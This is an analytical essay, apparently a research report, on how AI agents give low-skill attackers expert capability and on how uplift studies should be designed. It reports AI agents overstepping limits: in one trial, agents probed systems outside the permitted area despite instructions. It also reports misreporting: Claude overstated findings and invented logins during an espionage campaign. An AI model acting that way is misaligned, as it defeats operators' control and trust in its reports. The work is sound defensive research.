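People seldom state the second step, but it is part of STIX's definitions. Attackers rated "none" cannot launch targeted attacks, and those rated "minimal" cannot do their own research on targets. BabidiGhost, who couldn't find his own output files, would belong near the bottom of this scale. Yet his agent researched his targets and wrote its own attack tools, which STIX associates with "advanced" attackers. A single rating could describe either his own skill or his attacks, but not both.

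The assumption was already doubtful in 2013. The Defense Science Board noted that low-tier attackers could use very sophisticated tools once someone else had developed and exposed them, and that attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000. The Defense Department's test teams "invariably" got into its networks using Tier I and II methods.

The board thought protecting every military system from the best attackers was neither feasible nor affordable, so it recommended better defences against Tiers I to IV and deterrence against Tiers V and VI. A clinic that prepares only for Tier I takes a much bigger risk than the department would by following that advice.

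### What a tier bundles together

A high tier implies skill, money, patience, access, intent and a certain attitude to risk. OASIS Open tries to separate skill from resources, noting that a brilliant attacker may have little money and an unskilled one may have the resources of a crime ring. But its definition of "innovator" includes good funding and teamwork, and it reserves "strategic" for states.

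Combining these attributes did less harm when they tended to rise together. AI supplies some of them and not others.

| Attribute | Does AI supply it? |
|---|---|
| Skill | Much of it, for established methods, but the operator still has to judge results and stay hidden |
| Money | No, but it makes attacks cheaper: BabidiGhost's recorded bill for the model was about $27 |
| Patience | Partly, since an agent can work all night, but the operator has to be willing to wait months for a result |
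| Access | Only what an agent can find or break into online, and not a bribed employee or a place in a supplier's factory |
| Intent | No, although agents can suggest targets and ways to make money |
| Tolerance of risk | No, although operators may take risks that they don't notice |

AI should therefore make the most difference to people who lacked only skill. A former employee may know which systems matter, remember a password that nobody changed, and badly want to do harm. A ranking by skill would put that person in Tier I, but an AI agent could supply most of the skill they lack.

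Someone using an AI agent may also have the technical capability of a Tier II or III attacker but only the money and patience of a Tier I attacker, a combination that fits none of the board's tiers.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The best-known case of an agent running most of an intrusion is a Chinese-backed campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

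The group relied mostly on publicly available security tools, so a list of its methods looks ordinary. Guru and colleagues found that it used 30 techniques, spread over 13 of the 14 stages and goals in the ATT&CK catalogue, and that dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles. They therefore attributed its maximum risk score to orchestration.

The comparison is good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to rank attackers, but weaker evidence that orchestration has replaced skill. Because the score is a sum, a total of 100 requires full marks on every part, presumably including the grade for technical sophistication. Government victims and a link to a state would also have raised the score, regardless of how the group used Claude. A ranking by sophistication would probably have put this group near the top too.

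Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign offers limited support for that, because the attackers were well-resourced professionals who built their own framework and apparently passed their access on to other teams. They also had to check Claude's work carefully, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including logins that didn't work. A novice with the same framework might have believed these errors.

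### Has MITRE added orchestration?

In June 2026, ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack and changes course without human help. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded matched existing entries, but the catalogue had no way to describe how an agent had linked those actions. Anthropic was discussing the problem with MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK.

MITRE published a new version of its catalogue on 13 October. According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), it includes "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The part covering ordinary organisations' networks now has 227 main techniques, up from 222 in MITRE's April *Updates* (2026).

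Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a free study aid, lists three of the new techniques. Two are forms of prompt injection, which means feeding an AI system text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and the third is "anti-automation evasion". None of them concerns orchestration, and MITRE's summary of the release does not mention it. The phrase "AI-enabled" could include orchestration, however, so it is unclear whether MITRE has closed the gap. MITRE (2026) has also expanded its ATLAS catalogue to cover more threats involving agents, but ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, not attackers who use AI against other targets, such as a hospital.

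An entry for orchestration would give defenders a common name for it, but they would still have to detect it. Speed is one possible sign, since the espionage group's agents made several requests a second at peak, though an attacker can slow an agent down to avoid notice.

### Where tiers still help

States still have advantages that a novice with an agent lacks. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted attacks are noisy, while Chinese hackers have begun to use slow ones that are harder to detect. A slow attack requires an operator who can wait, and usually an employer who will keep paying that operator.

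Physical access is an even clearer advantage. The Defense Science Board illustrated its top tiers with a Soviet operation that bugged 16 IBM typewriters used in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The bugs transmitted nearly every keystroke to Soviet listeners. Soviet officers could plant them because they had unrestricted access to equipment at customs checkpoints. The United States found out only after a tip from a partner intelligence service, and about 25 engineers then worked six days a week to find the alteration. An AI agent might help design such a device today, but it couldn't give the operator physical access to the equipment.

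Tiers therefore remain useful for deciding which few systems need protection from bribed insiders, tampered equipment and attackers who will keep trying for years. A weapons maker or an AI company with valuable model weights has good reason to plan for all three. Most town governments can't, and trying would take money from defences that would help them more.

Basic defences are useful against states too. The board warned that top-tier attackers hide among the mass of low-level attacks, and blocking simple methods forces a state to give up or risk exposing its better methods.

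### A town hall rewrites its threat model

Suppose a town hall based its old threat model on who would attack it. It expected bored teenagers and opportunistic criminals, so it bought antivirus software and did not plan for anyone taking over its whole network.

That may once have been reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 low-skilled people attack the town hall each year, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over its account system. The yearly risk is about 1%. If agents raise each person's chance to 1 in 200, the yearly risk rises to 63%, even though all the attackers are still low-skilled. If better defences then block 19 of every 20 attacks that would have succeeded, the risk falls to about 5%.

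The real risk would be lower than 63% if attackers using the same agent all failed at the same point, but the town hall can't count on that.

A better threat model asks what any motivated person could now attempt, and what would stop it. The answers might look like this:

| What someone could attempt | What would stop or limit it |
|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen or guessed password | A second login check and strong administrator passwords |
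| Exploiting a known flaw in a program open to the internet | Prompt updates, or closing the program to outsiders |
| Taking over the account system and deleting backups | Separate administrator accounts and a backup kept offline |
| Tricking staff into paying a false invoice | A call to a known phone number before changing bank details |
| Tampering with pumps or heating controls | A separate network for that equipment |

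Most of these risks are familiar from recent attacks, such as BabidiGhost's theft of archives from 13 town halls. A town hall could also accept administrators' logins only from approved locations, as the banks that kept him out did.

The last row seems plausible even for an unskilled attacker. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities, describes an attacker with no demonstrated expertise in industrial equipment. Within hours of entering a utility's office network, the attacker had identified a possible route to the control systems and begun to pursue it. WaterISAC does not consider such attacks highly sophisticated, and mainly advises utilities to fix common weaknesses and detect intruders early.

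The new threat model may not require many new kinds of defence, because attackers with AI still mostly use familiar methods, as THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) also reports. But the town hall may have to respond faster, because an alert that waits until Monday morning is much less useful if an intruder can move from one network towards another within hours.

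Asking who might attack still helps, because motives suggest what needs protection. A clinic should expect thieves to want patient records, and an angry former employee might want to delete them. But it is a mistake to rule out attack methods based on who the likely attackers are. The clinic may also decide that it can't stop a state that has bribed its software supplier, and instead prepare to treat patients for a week using paper records.

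### Thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers also sort people by skill when they decide how dangerous a model is. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, which excludes people with no training. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold was to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

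This division is useful if experts and novices get different kinds of help from the same model. But if an agent can supply the missing expertise, a model that helps an expert design something new may also let a novice do much of the design. Developers could then no longer assume that expert-level help is dangerous only when the few existing experts use it. Laboratory work still separates the two groups because someone has to do it by hand, but that limit is much weaker for hacking.

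Scaffolding can also improve after a developer has tested the model. A novice who fails with a plain chatbot might succeed a few months later with a free framework such as ARTEX, even though the model hasn't changed. Any conclusion about what novices can do with a model therefore applies only to the scaffolding they had during testing.

The same OpenAI framework set its "High" threshold for hacking without mentioning the user's skill. A model could reach it by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses. This threshold is close to the town hall's new question, and it still works when novices and experts become harder to tell apart. But it leaves out how many people could use that ability, which a developer can learn only by testing people with different levels of competence.

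## Choosing participants for uplift studies

Researchers call such tests uplift studies. They recruit comparable people, choose at random who gets AI, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random choice matters because people who decide for themselves to use AI may already be more able or more motivated than people who don't. For a given kind of person:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

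The result of an uplift study applies only to the kind of person who took part. Suppose that 90% of experts can do a task unaided but no novice can. An AI model might raise the experts' success rate to 92% and the novices' to 50%, and do nothing for people who can't follow its instructions. A developer could then report an uplift of 2 percentage points, 50 points or zero for the same model, depending on whom it recruited.

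A trial with novices tests whether AI creates new attackers, while a trial with experts tests whether it makes existing attackers more dangerous. A developer that runs only one kind of trial learns little about the other risk.

### Trials of weapons planning

Most published trials concern biological weapons, and the early ones found little uplift. In 2024 OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, in which some participants had GPT-4 as well as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. But OpenAI recruited both experts and beginners, which few later studies have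 done.

RAND also published a trial in 2024 in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, and found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial had a more worrying result. According to Gupta and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But each group had only eight to ten people, so one unusual participant could have changed the ratio a lot. For example, if ten aided people averaged 50 points and ten unaided people scored 20 each, the ratio would be 2.5. If one of the unaided people had scored 80 instead, the ratio would be 1.9.

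Some evaluations that companies describe as human testing involve no novices. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts graded the model's responses to 120 biology questions. When the model answered directly, its answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. These scores describe what the model could tell a novice, but not whether a novice would have understood the answers, acted on them, or found the same information online.

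Amazon later sponsored a much larger trial (Gupta et al.), in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and the new version no longer met the standard.

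The trial had unusually explicit rules about who could take part. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they thought they could not turn a model's instructions into action. That is plausible for laboratory work, but whether untrained people can do this is one of the questions an uplift study should test. The assumption is a poor one for hacking, where an agent can carry out the instructions itself.

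The study excluded experts partly because their existing ability would inflate the measured effect. Randomisation should prevent this, because there would be experts both with and without the model and their existing ability would cancel out. If experts gained less than novices, including them would lower the average uplift. The better reason for excluding them is that most safety frameworks are designed to assess whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and experts are not in that group. But a trial without experts can't show whether the model would help an expert do something worse than they could without it.

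### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer and found that those with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and found no uplift on its main measure.

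The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large improvement but closer to 3.4-fold. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while unaided experts scored 22.2%.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, only ten novices, all from outside science and engineering, took the written tests. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time". The comparison is good evidence that AI greatly narrowed the gap in answering questions, but it doesn't establish that the novices reached expert level.

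One of the eight sets of tasks, a virology design problem, showed no uplift. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, probably because everyone had been given the key research paper. Uplift therefore depends on what resources the comparison group already has, as well as on who is in it.

The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks in summer 2025. Its participants had no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques, and they worked without protocols or human help. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

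The tasks explain the difference between the studies better than the models do. Participants in both studies could use leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On a computer, a novice could often complete the task by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, participants also needed what Kenney called *mētis*, the practical know-how to carry out the answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work.

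Participants' lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave participants wrong advice, and that 2026 models do better. The errors mattered most in a task that involved choosing and joining pieces of DNA. AI may have helped participants grow cells, which 69% managed with it and 55% without it. But they had to complete all three tasks to count as successful, so bad advice on one task could cancel out the AI's help with another.

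The trial was also too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A less strict measure suggests some benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

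The laboratory result therefore doesn't prove that novices can't benefit from AI. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, a study could find little uplift on difficult tasks but more on simpler ones that are still dangerous.

### Novices and experts in cybersecurity

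The closest thing to a trial comparing novices with experts in cybersecurity is a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recruited 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person studied two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers graded their written explanations and divided each score by the time taken.

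AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to a level that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The experts gained almost nothing, and the AI's false claims about security flaws sometimes misled them.

There are three reasons not to apply this result directly to attackers. First, participants chose their own labels, and the "novices" had an average of two years' experience, so they were not novices in the sense used here. Second, the models were from 2024, and they explained code and answered questions rather than working as agents. Third, the task was to understand a program, not to break into a network.

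A more recent trial used an agent on a realistic network, but included no novices. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who test an organisation's security by attacking it with permission. They matched the testers by experience into 20 pairs and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

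Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without it. The average score was about 66 with the agent and 27 without it, but someone without the agent got the highest individual score. When run on its own, the agent scored 76, higher than either group's average, but never reached an internal system.

The trial is strong evidence that an agent can give experienced people a large uplift, contrary to what the reverse engineering study might suggest. It also shows how a person can contribute. One participant stopped when the agent reported that no opportunities remained. Another received a similar assessment but told the agent to explore more widely, and the agent then got into the internal network. A stubborn novice might have given the same instruction, but the trial included no novices, so it could not test this.

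Two other studies show why the comparison group matters. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live university hacking contest in which 41 people worked with AI while agents attempted the same challenges alone. Nobody worked on those challenges without AI, so the contest can't measure uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of one newcomer to hacking contests, who used an agent framework, with unaided scores from a national contest. The newcomer was a skilled IT professional whose own unaided score is unknown.

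As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have had true novices and experts attack the same network with and without an AI agent. Such a trial would most directly test the disputed question of how far skill still limits attackers.

### Why ratios mislead

Studies often report uplift as a ratio, which can make a small improvement look larger than a big one. If AI raises novices' success rate from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4, but only three more novices in every 100 succeed. If it raises experts' success rate from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but 20 more experts in every 100 succeed.

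The same thing happens with real results:

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices answering biology problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 |
| Novices growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 1.2 | 14 |
| Experienced testers reaching internal systems (Yu and colleagues) | 15% | 65% | 4.3 | 50 |

The ratio is nearly three times as large for the biology problems as for growing cells, although AI added slightly fewer successes on the biology problems. The result for growing cells was not quite statistically significant, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

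Ratios also have a ceiling. People who succeed 40% of the time unaided can improve at most 2.5-fold, to 100%. Experts will therefore tend to show smaller ratios than novices, even when they gain more percentage points. A ratio published without the starting rate is hard to interpret, because an uplift of 2.53 could mean an increase from 2% to about 5% or from 30% to 76%.

Extra successes per person don't show which group is more dangerous, because there may be many more novices. In the first example, giving AI to one expert adds as many expected successes as giving it to 6.7 novices. If 500 experts and 10,000 novices each attacked once, AI would add 100 successful attacks by experts and 300 by novices. Researchers should therefore publish both success rates, so that others can combine them with their own estimates of how many people might attack. They also need to grade how much harm a success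 would do, since an expert's success may do much more than a novice's.

### Who is missing from the studies

**People with little education.** Most trials recruit from universities. Undergraduates made up 81% of participants in the laboratory trial, and Amazon's trial required a college-level course for every weapon type except nuclear. People who left school early might gain less from AI because they struggle to follow its answers, or more because they start with less knowledge. The existing trials can't distinguish between these possibilities.

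**Persistent offenders.** Volunteers work for a fixed period and usually have no strong reason to succeed. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan, plus four more if they revised it, and the experts who graded the plans were told to remember that a real attacker might have weeks or months. Persistence can turn a small uplift into a large one. If AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 4%, the chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts rises from 39% to 87%. A one-day trial could therefore underestimate an attacker who keeps trying for months.

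Uplift studies could include people who are good at directing AI but new to the task. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Someone who knew when to trust the model, or how to make several models check each other, might have scored closer to 49%.

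A few such people have taken part in trials. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating models, and Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. In the laboratory trial, neither earlier experience with AI nor heavier use of it clearly predicted who would benefit. But that analysis covered only one task, and using a chatbot often does not mean someone can run agents well. A better test would recruit software engineers who use agents every day but have no security training.

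**Impaired people.** None of these trials deliberately recruited people who were drunk, exhausted or in a mental crisis. The idea that scaffolding could make up for an impaired operator's poor memory and attention is therefore untested in both experiments and real attacks.

Even a trial that included all these groups could miss a rare but dangerous person. If none of 75 novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Among 100,000 similar people who were willing to try, a 4% rate would mean about 4,000 successes. An average can also hide large benefits to a few people. If AI raised the success rate of one person in 20 by 40 points and did nothing for everyone else, the average uplift would be only 2 points.

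### Ethical limits and stand-ins for impairment

Researchers can't close all these gaps by recruiting more widely, because nobody should carry out a real attack for a study. Weapons trials have to use written plans or safer laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, and a separate group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results.

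Hacking trials are easier to make safe because participants can attack a copy of a network, but the copy has to be isolated. In the trial of penetration testers, 15 of the 20 people with an agent tested something outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without one. Sometimes the agent did this even though the participant had told it to stay within the limits. If the network had been connected to the internet, an agent might have attacked the systems of people outside the trial.

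Recruiting active criminals would be much harder to justify. They could learn new methods from the study and use its payments to fund crime, and a court might demand the study's records. A safer option is to give people with past convictions an ordinary task that requires similar abilities, such as moving a service to a new server, provided that taking part can't affect their sentence or parole.

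It would also be wrong to recruit people in a mental crisis for attack training, and they might be unable to give meaningful consent. Small amounts of alcohol are not always off limits, since Exum gave students vodka in a supervised experiment. But most research on impairment would probably need milder stand-ins:

- Interruptions test whether someone can resume a long task after losing track of it.
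- Time pressure tests whether someone still checks the agent's work when they feel rushed.
- One night of reduced sleep tests attention and judgement, though researchers would have to screen volunteers and get them home safely.

These conditions don't reproduce rage, psychosis or addiction, so a result would apply only to the abilities they reduce. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) comes closest to using one of them. It describes an experiment in which freelance software developers repair security flaws under time pressure, with help from AI. The developers are not impaired, and their task is defensive.

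To find out whether scaffolding makes up for impairment, researchers would have to vary both. Suppose rested people complete a harmless server task 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with an agent that keeps a plan and a progress file. People who are repeatedly interrupted complete it 30% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the agent. The agent then adds 20 percentage points for rested people and 40 for interrupted people. Interruption lowers the completion rate by 30 points without the agent and by 10 with it, so the agent would have made up for two-thirds of the drop.

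The researchers should also plant a few errors in the agent's work and count how many each group notices. If the argument about stored instructions is right, interrupted people should finish much more of the task with an agent than without one, but still miss more of the agent's errors than other people do.

### A design that crosses skill with AI

A better cyber trial would recruit both novices and experts and randomly give each person no AI, a chatbot, or an agent with full scaffolding. Everyone would attack the same kind of isolated network. The scaffolding should be ready-made, because a novice who had to build it would really be taking a test of programming. The success rates below are invented:

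| | No AI | Chat only | Full scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Experts | 40% | 50% | 70% |

In this example, scaffolding gives novices an uplift of 35 points and experts 30. Comparing chat with scaffolding shows that most of the novices' gain comes from the agent's ability to act rather than from better information.

Novices with scaffolding also do as well as unaided experts. That comparison matters most for the skill bottleneck and for attribution, because it shows whether an attack that once required an expert still does. But experts with scaffolding succeed 70% of the time, 30 points above novices with the same agent. "Novices can now match experts" and "skill still matters" would both be true, because the first compares novices with experts who lack AI and the second compares them with experts who have it.

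Researchers can randomly assign access to AI but not skill. Experts may also be older, richer or more patient than novices, so a trial could show how much AI helped each group but not that training alone caused the difference between them. Including a group of people who are skilled with AI agents but new to security would help to distinguish skill with agents from skill in security.

Much of this is established practice, but nobody appears to have combined it in one trial of attacks:

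| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Assigning AI at random | Established |
| Grading results without knowing who had AI | Established in biology and weapons planning |
| Testing novices and experts with and without AI | Done for reverse engineering by Basque and colleagues |
| Running the AI alone for comparison | Done by Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues |
| Comparing assisted novices with unaided experts | Done for biology questions and reverse engineering |
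| Comparing no AI, chat and full scaffolding at each skill level | Proposal |
| Adding a group skilled at directing AI but new to the task | Proposal |
| Adding interruption, time pressure or lost sleep | Proposal for attack tasks |

### What the trial would cost

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

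people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 people per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 4% takes about 420 per group, even though the rise is proportionally much larger, because so few people succeed in either group.

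In the invented example, small groups would be enough to detect the largest effects. The trial would need about 20 novices per group to detect the rise from 5% to 40%, and about 40 experts per group to detect the rise from 40% to 70%. Detecting the experts' 10-point gain from a chatbot would take about 390 per group. If all six groups were that size, the trial would need 2,340 people, half of them experts.

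Proving that AI helps novices more than experts would be harder still. If novices gained 35 points and experts gained 30, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each of four groups to detect the difference. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 200 per group.

A finding of no significant difference also doesn't show that assisted novices match unaided experts, because the trial may have been too small to detect a gap. The researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap they would ignore. If both groups really succeed 40% of the time, ruling out a novice disadvantage of 10 percentage points requires about 380 people per group, and ruling out one of 20 points requires about 95.

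A sensible first trial might therefore leave out the chat-only groups and put 95 people in each of the other four, for a total of 380 people, including 190 experts. Yu and colleagues paid each tester about $150 for the day, so participants would cost roughly $57,000 at that rate, before staff, computers and AI use. Recruiting the experts would probably be harder than paying them. Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, used students partly because studies with professionals are difficult to run.

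Researchers can recruit fewer participants by having each person do one task with AI and another without it, as Basque and colleagues did. The developers' experiment in *Helpful or Harmful?* needs only 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect, partly because it uses this approach. However, people who use the AI first may learn something from it and apply that in the second task, which would make the uplift look too small. The two tasks therefore have to be equally difficult but different enough to prevent this.

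Giving credit for partial progress also makes a small trial more informative, as it did in the laboratory. But the researchers would still have to report complete successes separately. The agent that worked alone in Yu and colleagues' trial scored highly by making many separate findings, but it never got past the outer part of the network.
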